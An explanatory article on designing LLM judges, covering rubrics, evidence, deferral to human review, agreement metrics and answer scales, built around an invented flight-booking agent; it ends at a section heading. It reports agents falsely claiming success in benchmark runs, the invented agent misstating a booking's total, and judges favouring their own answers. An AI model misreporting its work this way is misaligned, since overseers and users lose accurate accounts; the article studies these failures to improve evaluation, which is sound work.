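# Rubrics, evidence and deferral to human review for LLM judges

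## What an LLM judge does and what its designer controls

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of another AI system against written instructions. Developers use them to compare models, test new versions of a product and supply the reward signal for training other models. The graded work may be a one-line answer, a long report, or everything an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) did during a task.

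LLM judging fills a gap between two older methods, automatic metrics and human grading. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, long standard for translation and summarisation, score how closely a text matches a reference text. They suit tasks with a fixed target, but a good travel blog post about Hawaii may share hardly a phrase with any reference. That task comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions for chatbots that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They thought it "extremely challenging" to write a rule-based program that could grade the answers, and used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead. GPT-4's preferences matched those of human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans matched one another. Human grading is still the reference standard, but it is slow and costly, and raters disagree (You,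 Cai and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*).

By 2026, LLM judges were common enough to be covered in official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents public bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) describes automated evaluations, "often" with an LLM as grader, as increasingly central to how organisations measure AI. It also warns that deciding to automate encourages evaluators to measure what a machine can score easily, which may not be what they wanted to measure.

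### Rubric and evidence in, verdict out

You and colleagues write the judge as a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the item being evaluated, C is all the accompanying context, and ŷ is the verdict. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists the parts in more detail. The inputs are the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item and, optionally, a reference answer. The outputs are a result, an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

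It helps to split a judge's input into instructions and facts. The instructions are the **rubric**, the full set of criteria with their answer scales and weights. A **criterion** is one statement that the judge decides separately, such as "the booked fare is refundable". The facts are the **evidence package**, which is everything else the judge sees about the case. It can include the user's messages, a log of the agent's actions, database entries, and an **expected answer**, which is a reference solution or a list of required facts. The **verdict** is the judge's decision on a criterion or on the whole case.

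*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) implements this scheme as open-source software. It sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call. The judge must answer that the work meets the criterion, that the work does not meet it, or that it cannot tell, and must give a reason of one or two sentences. A reviewer can check the reason, but Rao and Callison-Burch caution that language models' explanations are rationalisations after the fact. A sensible reason is therefore weak evidence of how the judge reached its verdict.

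The designer picks the judge model and controls what it is asked, what it is shown and which answers it may give. A judge in the basic form above has only x and C, so even the strongest model cannot take account of a database entry missing from its input. Some newer judges can fetch such evidence themselves.

### An invented example: the flight booking

In this invented example, a user asks a booking agent for the cheapest refundable flight from Lisbon to Berlin on 12 May, for under €250 in total and without extras. The user then changes the date to 13 May. The agent searches, books, and replies, "Booked, refundable, €231 in total". The booking database shows a flight on 13 May with a refundable fare of €231 and a seat charge of €18. The saved search results include only the first 20 of 34 fares, and €231 is the lowest refundable price among those 20.

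| Point to decide (invented case) | What the evidence shows | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Flight on 13 May | Database entry: 13 May | Pass |
| Refundable fare | Database entry: refundable | Pass |
| Under €250 in total | €231 + €18 = €249 | Pass |
| No extras | Seat charge of €18 | Fail |
| Reply gives the true total | Reply: €231; database entry: €249 | Fail |
| Cheapest refundable fare | 14 of 34 fares missing | Needs review |

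The agent stayed one euro under the price limit, but it bought something the user had ruled out and then misreported the total. The judge outputs **needs review** when it sends a case to a person instead of deciding it. Researchers also call this deferral or abstention.

The evidence in the table comes from the **record** and the **final state**. The record, which papers also call the transcript, trace or trajectory, is the log of the run. It contains the messages, the agent's tool calls and their results. The final state is the state of the environment after the run, which here is the entry in the booking database. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also explains the difference with a flight-booking agent. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

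Agents sometimes claim success when they have failed. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents control robots, an agent can end an attempt with a report and a claim of success or failure, and it never sees the benchmark's own check of the result. Across three configurations, agents wrongly claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts. A judge that accepted those claims without checking them would have passed all of those attempts.

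Checking only the final state can miss problems that appear only in the record. In the invented booking, the final state shows the seat charge but not the change of date or the agent's misleading reply. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes a check of this kind in τ-Bench, a benchmark for agents that talk to a simulated user, which counts a task as solved if the run ends in a state equivalent to a predefined target. This check overlooks how efficiently the agent worked and how it treated the user. The target can also be too narrow. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy of a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-Bench. The model "failed" the task as written, although its solution was better for the user.

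### Code checks, LLM judges and human graders

A judge is one of three kinds of grader, and often not the one to try first. A **code check** is a program that tests an exact condition. In the invented case, a few lines of code could read the database entry, compare the date, and add €18 to €231. Code is fast and cheap and gives the same result every time, but it is brittle. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that has agents reproduce published results. Anthropic traced part of the shortfall to grading that rejected the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after fixes to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive agent setup.

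An LLM judge can handle variation that nobody listed in advance. For example, whether an agent's reply would mislead the user about the price depends on what the reply means, and a program that searches for certain words will miss many ways of misleading someone. However, a judge costs more to run than code and may give a different answer on a second run. Developers calibrate both code and LLM judges against human graders, whose time is scarce.

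Anthropic advises using code where possible, an LLM where necessary, and people sparingly, for validation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to validate any automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. Human judgements can also be wrong, and Anthropic considers a task good if two experts working separately would reach the same verdict.

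A judge can grade one output or compare two. In pairwise comparison, as Zheng and colleagues call it, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems, so 8 systems make 28 pairs and 80 make 3,160. Grading answers one at a time avoids this growth, but it may miss small differences, and absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

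Single-output grading also checks whether a piece of work meets its requirements, which a comparison doesn't. If two booking agents both violated the requirements by adding a seat charge, a judge comparing them would still pick a winner. Much of the early research on judges used comparisons, so its error rates are only a rough guide to those of single-output grading.

### Counting a judge's errors

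A **false pass** is a verdict that passes work that should fail, such as a "pass" on the "no extras" point in the invented booking. A **false fail** is the reverse, such as a "fail" on the date. The simplest measure of a judge is how often it agrees with human graders, and that figure flatters judges whenever most of the work is good. Suppose, again as an invention, that a person and a judge each grade 100 bookings:

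| Invented counts | Human: pass | Human: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Judge: fail | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 76 + 10 = 86 bookings. Yet a judge that passed everything without reading it would have agreed on 80. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement pₒ is 0.86. The chance agreement pₑ is how often two graders would agree if each kept their own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. It is 0.80 × 0.86 for passes plus 0.20 × 0.14 for fails, or 0.716. So κ = (0.86 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716) ≈ 0.51, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge that passes everything gets 0. Kappa still combines both kinds of error into one number, so it doesn't show that the judge passed half of the bad bookings, which is a more serious problem than a κ of 0.51 suggests.

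Published figures show a similar drop. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models. On MT-Bench the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with human raters 84.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. Chance explains only part of that gap, since the paper puts chance agreement near one third, which would give a kappa of about 0.77. The agreement rate also excludes pairs that humans called ties, while the kappa probably includes them. On JudgeBench, whose labels mark objective correctness rather than preference as in MT-Bench, kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, so the choice of judge model matters a great deal there.

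Early research on LLM judges was largely about their biases. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Padding an answer with a reworded copy of its own list fooled Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 in 8.7%. In 2026, Norman and colleagues found almost no effect of length in their comparisons, while the effect of position ranged from negligible in Gemini 2.5 Pro to large in the small model Qwen 3 8B. Newer judges still favor their own style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rank their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Each model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight, and using a rubric made little difference.

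### Three ways to misjudge the booking

A better model would reduce some of these errors, but the ones below come from the judge's design. The invented booking alone can produce all of them.

Anthropic warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgments. If a rubric's only criterion is "The agent handled the booking well", the judge may decide on one run that the right date, a refundable fare and a total under €250 outweigh an €18 seat, and pass the booking, then fail it on the next run over the misstated price. Either verdict fits the criterion. A narrower criterion, "The booking contains no paid extras", doesn't require the judge to weigh the booking's merits against its faults.

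If the judge has the same narrow criterion but sees only the conversation, it will probably report that the booking has no extras, because nothing in the conversation contradicts "€231 in total". That would be a false pass. If the judge sees the database entry but not the user's second message, it will get the extras right but the date wrong, because 13 May now looks like the agent's mistake. In both cases the judge may have reasoned correctly from the evidence it had.

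The last error can occur even when the criterion is clear and the designer has supplied all the available evidence. Suppose the criterion is "The agent booked the cheapest refundable fare", but the file of search results was truncated and fourteen fares are missing. A judge that has to answer yes or no must either assume that none of the missing fares was both refundable and cheaper, or penalize the agent for the truncated file. Either answer is a guess, and the results don't distinguish it from verdicts based on evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch list forced judgments under uncertainty among the known failure modes of LLM judges, and Anthropic suggests instructing the judge to return "Unknown" when it lacks the information. Each "Unknown" lowers the judge's **coverage**, the share of cases it decides itself, and leaves a person to find the missing information.

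## Writing criteria that a judge can apply

### What makes a criterion decidable

A criterion is decidable if competent graders who see the same evidence would reach the same verdict on it. "The agent handled the booking well" is not decidable. Two published guides to writing criteria mostly agree on how to fix such criteria. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) gave their guide to native speakers who wrote rubrics for questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) gave theirs to a language model.

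Under both guides, each criterion tests one thing. The criterion "The booking is refundable and costs under €250" tests two. A refundable booking at €260 should fail, but a judge may give credit for the condition it meets, and a bare "fail" doesn't show which condition it missed. Abdoli and colleagues have writers split any criterion that joins conditions with "and". Tkachenko and colleagues make an exception for parts that only make sense together.

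The judge must also be able to check the criterion from the evidence it has. In Rubricon, the judge sees one criterion and one answer, without the original question, so the criterion must contain any fact the judge needs. Abdoli and colleagues would replace "Mentions the capital of Canada" with "Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa". But a mistake in the criterion then affects every verdict. If the rubric writer for the invented booking overlooked the user's second message and wrote "12 May", the judge would fail every agent that booked the right day.

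A criterion should follow from the task as the agent received it. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer tasks. If a task asks for a script without naming a file path, but the tests check for it at a particular path, a good agent can fail. Criteria can still include requirements the user didn't state. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, point out that a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if nobody mentions them. Telling an implied requirement from an invented one takes judgment, and is probably the hardest part of writing a rubric.

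Thresholds need exact wording. METR, which measures the capabilities of AI models, found tasks in its own benchmark that told agents to reach a certain score, while the grading required them to exceed it. According to Anthropic, models that followed the instruction scored worse than models that ignored it. Similar problems arise when a criterion doesn't make clear whether it applies to some cases or all of them. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a criterion about parameterising similar tests (merging them into one test that runs on several inputs). GPT-5.4 passed code in which some tests did this and others still repeated one another. The words "all similar tests" would have made that verdict harder to justify.

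Including an exact number in a criterion doesn't guarantee agreement. When Rao and Callison-Burch sorted criteria by type, disagreement was highest for those with a numerical threshold, at 36.7% compared with 21.5% overall, although the 36.7% is based on only 30 judgments. Criteria about critical analysis had 27.9% disagreement across 513 judgments. A plausible explanation for the result on thresholds is that a judge has to count or calculate before applying them, which is work better left to code.

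Finally, someone has to decide how to handle borderline cases. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) analyzed a contested answer from Thailand's bar exam. Three human examiners and three LLM judges agreed on which citation the candidate had left out but disagreed on the mark, because the marking rules did not cover answers of this kind. One examiner marked strictly, two marked generously, and the LLMs' marks fell in between. Both the strict and the generous marks were consistent with the rules, so a better judge model would not have resolved the dispute.

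Gaps of this kind are easy to miss because judges fill them silently. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's rubric for political bias, which uses terms such as "legitimate viewpoints". Political traditions disagree about which viewpoints are legitimate, so the judge has to pick one reading. Judges also fill gaps when criteria conflict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested six open-weight judges on comparisons in which the criteria favoured different answers and the rubric didn't rank the criteria. With reasoning switched off, the judges named a winner that the rubric didn't support in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts.

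### From one criterion to six

The first step in replacing the criterion "The agent handled the booking well" is to list what the user asked for. In the invented case, the first five items in the table below come from the user's two messages. The sixth, a truthful report of the purchase, is implied.

The next step is to turn each item into a statement about the result. For example, a judge can check "The booked fare is refundable" in the database. "The agent looked for a refundable fare" describes an effort, and the agent could still have booked something else. The borderline rules come after this step.

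| | Criterion (invented case) | Borderline rule |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The booking is for a flight from Lisbon to Berlin on 13 May. | The local date of departure counts, so landing after midnight passes. |
| C2 | The booked fare is refundable. | A refund only in vouchers fails. |
| C3 | The total price of the booking is under €250. | The total includes taxes, fees and extras. Exactly €250 fails. |
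| C4 | The booking contains no paid extra that the user did not request. | Compulsory taxes and fees are not extras. |
| C5 | At the time of booking, no cheaper refundable fare existed for the booked route and date. | If several fares share the lowest price, any of them passes. |
| C6 | The agent's final reply agrees with the booking's entry in the database. | Rounding to the nearest euro passes. |

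Another designer might accept vouchers under C2. Either rule gives consistent verdicts, as long as the designer chooses one before the judge starts. With these rules the booking passes C1, C2 and C3, fails C4 and C6, and needs review on C5 because of the missing fares.

C1 tests both the route and the date. The exception that Tkachenko and colleagues allow applies here, because the right date on the wrong route is of no use to the user. A developer who wants to know whether agents get the route wrong or the date wrong should split C1 into two criteria.

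C5 refers to "the booked route and date" rather than to 13 May. An agent that booked the cheapest refundable fare on 12 May would fail C1 for the date, but it shouldn't also fail C5 for the same mistake.

The seat charge led to failures on both C4 and C6 because the agent made two separate mistakes, buying the seat and misreporting the total. If it had bought the seat and reported €249, it would have failed only C4. C3 and C4 are harder to separate. If the seat had cost €20, the total would have been €251, and the agent would have failed both criteria by buying it. A designer who finds that too harsh could exclude extras from C3, but the judge would then pass a booking on C3 even if it cost more than the user's limit. That would be a poor choice here, since the user set both limits.

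When two criteria risk overlapping, one can explicitly exclude faults that the other covers. *KLEAR* (2026) uses an LLM to audit exam questions. Its criterion on the answer options instructs the judge not to reargue whether the official answer is correct, because another criterion covers that.

An agent that books nothing passes C4, a weakness common to negative criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues have a model look for such criteria and propose positive rewrites, except where only the negative wording makes sense. "No extras" seems to be such an exception. The weakness does no harm as long as failing C1 fails the whole booking.

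The list has no criterion for politeness, the number of searches, or offering the user a choice of airlines. The user didn't ask for any of these, though they might come to mind when somebody thinks about handling a booking well.

### Rubric faults in the Universal Verifier

Language models that write rubrics often add such extras. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Universal Verifier, a judge for agents that operate websites, was developed at Microsoft. The judge uses GPT-5.2 to write a rubric for each task and then apply it. The researchers informally estimate that better rubrics account for roughly half of the judge's improvement in agreement with people.

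**Phantom criteria** are rubric requirements that the task never stated or needed. For example, one task was to find a live music event in Nashville on the ticket site Eventbrite, and then songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric also awarded points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent supplied none of these and scored 5 out of 9, a failure. An improved rubric dropped the three criteria, and the agent scored 5 out of 6, a success. The fix was an instruction to tie criteria to what the task requires and never to grade on information that the user didn't request.

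Early rubrics also penalized one mistake several times. Suppose one criterion is to identify the right neighbourhood and the next is to search for hotels there. An agent that gets the neighbourhood wrong loses points on both, even if its hotel search was sound. The Universal Verifier now grades each step on whether it was reasonable given what the agent knew at the time. For example, a user asked for the net worth of whichever member of NSYNC or the Backstreet Boys had the longest last name. The agent picked Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer. It lost points for the choice but not for the net worth it then looked up. This shows more fairly where the agent went wrong, but the user still got a wrong answer, so the Universal Verifier separately judges whether the agent achieved the user's goal.

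A third fault arose because, in early versions, a single model call wrote the rubric and scored the run. The model produced lenient criteria, or criteria that matched what the agent had done rather than what the user had asked for. In the invented booking, a model that had already seen the result might include the price limit, which the agent met, and leave out any criterion about extras. The Universal Verifier now writes its rubric from the task alone.

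But nobody can list every possible mistake in advance. For example, a user asked one agent to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, and the agent put the sensor in the shopping cart. Rosset and colleagues run a separate check for side effects like this after the agent has finished. Similarly, Abdoli and colleagues had experts write the positive criteria before any of the tested models had answered, then add negative criteria for the errors they found in each answer. Both approaches let graders add penalties after seeing the work but don't let them change what counts as success.

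Some criteria apply only under a condition. If a user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if there are none, a rubric with a criterion for each will fail every agent on one of them. The Universal Verifier marks such criteria as conditional and leaves them out of the score if the condition turns out to be false. One user asked for the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight, or for a statement that no flights were available. Flights existed, so the seat price counted for 4 of the 13 points; without flights, the score would have been out of 9.

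The six booking criteria also need a condition, because they assume that a refundable fare under €250 existed. If none did, the best result would be to book nothing and reply honestly, but an agent that did this would fail C1.

### Measuring the effect of rubric edits

Most advice about wording comes from experience rather than controlled tests. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested several rubric edits on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, both much weaker than the judges available in late 2026. Only the judges received the edited rubrics, since the human graders had used the originals.

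The first test used student essays on three assigned topics, with human scores for overall quality and for separate criteria such as organisation. The second used 50 instructions with five model outputs each. Three experts had given each output an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about its individual requirements. Huynh and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares how two graders rank the same work. A τ of 1 means both graders put the work in the same order, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

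For the separate criteria, the edited rubric added background on the task and three examples, one scored high, one medium and one low. The table shows the results for one essay topic. In both versions, the judge graded each criterion in its own call, so the columns differ only in the background and examples.

| Agreement with human scores (τ) | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, edited | Llama, original | Llama, edited |
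|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.474 | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Organisation | 0.497 | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.529 |
| Word choice | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.459 | 0.553 | 0.559 | 0.523 |
| Conventions | 0.362 | 0.472 | 0.491 | 0.487 |

The edits helped GPT-4o on all five criteria. They made Llama significantly worse on organisation, word choice and sentence fluency, and made no significant difference on the other two. The edited rubric brought GPT-4o to about the level Llama had reached without it, so Llama may have had less to gain from the examples. On the other two topics, GPT-4o improved on all eight criteria, while Llama's results barely changed on one topic and rose slightly on the other.

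In the instruction test, the same kind of edit had almost no effect. GPT-4o went from 0.464 to 0.471 and Llama from 0.445 to 0.426, and neither change was significant. Huynh and colleagues suggest this is because the example outputs came from other instructions with other requirements, whereas the example essays answered the same question as the essay under review. An example of a well-graded hotel booking might likewise do little to help a judge grading flight bookings.

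Adding more examples to a rubric does not always help. The original rubrics for overall essay quality came with 10 to 18 examples, which Huynh and colleagues cut to three. GPT-4o's agreement then fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on the topic in the table, but rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on another. Only the first topic's examples included explanations of their scores, so the explanations may matter more than the number of examples.

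Huynh and colleagues also conclude that complex rubrics tend to lower agreement, but the evidence is thin. On the topic with the most complex overall rubric, GPT-4o fit this pattern, agreeing with people better on four of the five separate criteria than on overall quality. Llama, however, agreed with people better on overall quality (0.576) than on any separate criterion. In the instruction test, both judges agreed with people better on the overall score than on the share of requirements met. Splitting a rubric into narrow criteria therefore doesn't automatically raise agreement, but unlike an overall score, it shows which requirement failed.

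The same edit helped one model and hurt another, so a developer has to test each edit on the judge that will do the grading.

### Who should write the criteria

Expert-written rubrics take a lot of work to produce. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 101 research tasks with 2,593 criteria, which took more than 2,800 hours of human work. For each task, one person drafted the criteria, a second reviewed them and a third made final adjustments. The experts were technically trained people working on subjects they knew, not specialists in each field.

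Sharma and colleagues then changed the wording of the criteria and measured how well a judge, apparently Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with human graders. They used macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to passes and fails. Adding short examples to the criteria raised the score by 0.01 to 0.03. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by about 0.20, in one case from 0.760 to 0.564. Part of that drop may be an artefact, because if the new wording changed a requirement, a judge that applied it correctly would disagree with people who had graded by the old wording. In that case, the rewriting would still have changed what the benchmark measures.

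Zhang and colleagues compared rubrics written by people with rubrics written by models. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers with a known human preference, and had people write a rubric for each pair from the instruction alone. Seven LLM judges then chose the better answer. They were right in 39% to 57% of cases without a rubric, 47% to 60% with rubrics they wrote themselves, and 73% to 85% with the human rubrics. GPT-5.1 went from 51.5% without a rubric to 54.6% with its own and 82.9% with the human ones.

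The gap is this large partly because Zhang and colleagues favoured pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, or in which judge models had reasoned badly. It would probably be smaller on ordinary work. But the pattern held for every judge, and generating more rubrics or refining them repeatedly didn't close the gap.

In two of their cases, the model's rubric favoured the worse answer. In the first, a user asked for Java code to convert SQL database queries to the MongoDB format "to handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric required the answer to say so and to cover a stated subset. The model's rubric required particular libraries and coverage of "all the cases", so the judge rejected the honest answer and accepted a partial converter that claimed to be complete. In the second, a user asked what 120,000 would amount to in savings over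 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The model's rubric rewarded an answer that assumed 3% and penalised one that asked for the rate.

This last case is less clear-cut, because Tkachenko and colleagues instruct their model to flag criteria that reward an answer for saying "data unavailable" when it could have made a reasonable assumption. The two groups want different behaviour from an AI system that lacks information, so a designer has to choose between the two behaviours for each product. A model that writes rubrics has no access to that choice unless someone states it.

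Model-written rubrics may be worse than none. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which naively generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%.

More careful methods do better. In Rubricon, GPT-5.1 drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then adds missing criteria and removes misleading ones. Tkachenko and colleagues used the finished rubrics to rank eight models' answers to each task, with GPT-5 mini as the judge, and compared the rankings with those from expert rubrics. The average rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.428, up from 0.359 for the first drafts. Two experts working separately wouldn't reach 1 either, but 0.428 is still low for a rubric meant to replace an expert's.

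Rubrics that disagree this much with experts can still be useful for training. HealthBench is a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Tkachenko and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on Rubricon's rubrics for some of the conversations, and its score on others, graded with the physicians' criteria, rose by 20.5%.

Rubrics written by experts also have faults. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded the chemistry section of one expert-written benchmark because its criteria were vague and inconsistent about how much numerical precision they required. They also found that the human-written answers in HealthBench didn't score highly under the benchmark's rubrics.

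Combining human and model work looks most promising. *RubricRAG* (2026) showed a model human rubrics for similar questions before it wrote a new one, and the resulting scores were closer to those from human rubrics than scores from the other methods tested. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived criteria from 3,079 expert-written Chinese financial reports, reasoning that the reports already show which analyses a professional would expect. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve a model's draft, but Sharma and colleagues avoided model drafts because reviewers may anchor on them. An expert could reduce that risk by listing the essential requirements before reading the draft.

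Agreement among several judges cannot replace the expert's judgment. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model that saw no human labels rewrote the criteria on which a panel of judges disagreed most. The judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with people did not increase.

### Valid solutions that the rubric did not foresee

A detailed rubric can fail good work that its author didn't anticipate. Examples are the flight-booking loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found and the answer of 96.12 that CORE-Bench rejected. Zhang and colleagues found that this risk is greater with model-written rubrics, in which 13.7% of criteria were strict but unnecessary, compared with 8.4% in human-written ones. A vague criterion such as "The agent handled the booking well" has the advantage of leaving room for a solution that nobody expected.

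The usual recommendation is that criteria should be strict about the result without prescribing how to reach it. Anthropic advises against checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers hadn't anticipated. Tkachenko and colleagues ask of each criterion whether an answer could pass it and still be wrong on the main point, and whether a correct answer reached another way could fail it.

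The criterion "The agent sorted the search results by price" would pass an agent that sorted the results and then booked the wrong fare, and fail one that found the cheapest fare without sorting. C5 covers the same concern but accepts any method of finding the fare.

Sometimes a task requires the agent to follow particular steps as well as reach the right result. A support agent may have to verify a customer's identity before it issues a refund, and if it skips the check, it fails that requirement even if the refund goes to the right person. The rubric should include a criterion for such a step if a policy or the user requires it, and the agent should know about the requirement.

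Grading results doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the definition of success can itself be too narrow, as it was in the flight-booking loophole. A vague criterion might have accepted Claude's solution, but it would also accept an agent that bought an €18 seat and described the booking pleasantly. For most products it seems better to keep the specific criteria, read the cases that fail, and correct a criterion when it has rejected good work.

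Reading those cases also shows whether the criterion was the problem. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task to change one default setting in the web framework Django. Four agents submitted patches that made the same effective change and nothing else. Three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24. The rubric was the same for all four, so loosening its criteria would have been the wrong way to fix the low score.

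## Answer scales, separate calls and the overall score

After writing the criteria, a designer has to choose which answers the judge may give, how many criteria it decides in one call, and how to combine its verdicts into an overall result.

### Yes-or-no answers, levels and categories

A **binary** criterion has a yes or no answer, as all six booking criteria do. An **ordinal** criterion has ordered levels, preferably with a description of each. For example, a designer could grade the clarity of the booking agent's reply on three levels. A level 1 reply leaves the user unsure which flight the agent booked, a level 2 reply makes the flight clear but not the refund terms, and a level 3 reply makes both clear. A **nominal** criterion has categories with no order, such as whether the agent booked through the airline, a travel agency or a comparison site.

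Rao and Callison-Burch used all three kinds in CHARM-100, a set of 100 chatbot conversations that they published with Autorubric. On the only binary criterion, factual accuracy, their judge Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference answer in 87.0% of cases. On the four ordinal criteria (satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity) it matched exactly in only 38% to 58% of cases, but came within one level in 85% to 93%. On the only nominal criterion, response length, it matched in 81.0% of cases, but it recognised only 14% of the overly long replies, compared with 70% of the overly brief ones.

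These numbers aren't enough to show that binary scales work better, although they seem to favour them. The criteria also differ in subject, and it may be easier to judge whether a reply is accurate than how helpful it is. A comparison with only one binary criterion can't separate the effect of scale from the effect of subject. Exact agreement also gets harder with more options, since a random guess is right half the time with two options and a fifth of the time with five.

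Kappa doesn't resolve this either. For the ordinal criteria, Rao and Callison-Burch used a weighted version that penalises a miss by the square of its distance from the right level, so near misses lower the score only slightly. Naturalness reached 0.719 on that measure, above the ordinary kappa of 0.642 for factual accuracy, but the two versions aren't directly comparable. The reference answers came from a language model, and some may be wrong.

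### Experiments that change only the scale

A fairer comparison of scales has judges answer the same question about the same work on each scale. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two small open-weight judges grade answers to medical and scientific questions, marking each criterion once as true or false and once from 0 to 10. They measured accuracy against the majority vote of three stronger models, not human labels. Compared with true-or-false answers, ratings made GPT-OSS-20B less accurate in all four settings and the much weaker Qwen2.5-3B more accurate in three of the four.

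Ratings did help when the judge's scores were used as the reward for training another model. The trained model was better in 10 of 16 comparisons. In this training, the model writes eight answers to each question and learns from the differences in their scores. It learns nothing if all eight tie, and ratings produce fewer ties than true-or-false verdicts. Fewer ties don't help a judge that only has to decide whether a booking is acceptable.

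The range of the scale also affects how closely LLM scores match human scores. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, score 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. The intraclass correlation between the average human and average LLM scores, which is 1 when the scores are identical, was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Everyone could use fractions, so the 0–5 scale was no coarser than the others, and the difference probably comes from how people and models use the numbers.

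However, the best range was 0–10 on MT-Bench and 0–100 on a test of sentence similarity. Each benchmark had only 25 items, so 0–5 is only a reasonable default. Scores from different scales also aren't interchangeable. When the same judge scored the same items on all three scales, its rescaled scores had an average intraclass correlation of 0.949 on a toxicity benchmark but only 0.740 on MT-Bench.

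A designer can also present the same level descriptions as an ordered scale or as unordered options. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested both formats on two decision models, which are classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. With unordered options, the verdict is the most probable option. With an ordered scale, the verdict is the average level, weighted by probability and rounded. Suppose a model gives level 1 a probability of 40%, and levels 2 and 3 a probability of 30% each. The verdict is level 1 if the options are unordered, but level 2 if they are ordered, because the weighted average is 1.9.

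On seven sets of human-graded texts, the ordered reading made a model called Jev significantly more accurate on four sets and did not make it significantly less accurate on any. Perplexity's Decider improved on two sets and got worse on two, so the choice needs testing for each model.

The same experiments suggest that an ordinal scale can depend on conventions missing from its descriptions. Human graders put 36.3% of their scores for language learners' essays at levels 4 and 5, while Jev and three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) put at most 4.2% there. The LLM judges matched the human level in 14% to 30% of cases, while individual human raters matched their colleagues in 51.4%. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed unwritten conventions about when an essay deserves a high level, but they cannot explain why the Decider matched the human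 level in 51.0% of cases using the same descriptions.

A five-level scale has four boundaries to define, while a binary criterion has one. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* uses only yes-or-no criteria because graded scoring needs extra scale design and more subjective calibration. A binary criterion is better for a requirement with a defensible threshold, such as a price under €250. Levels make sense when differences of degree matter, as they might for the clarity of a reply.

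### Judging criteria separately or together

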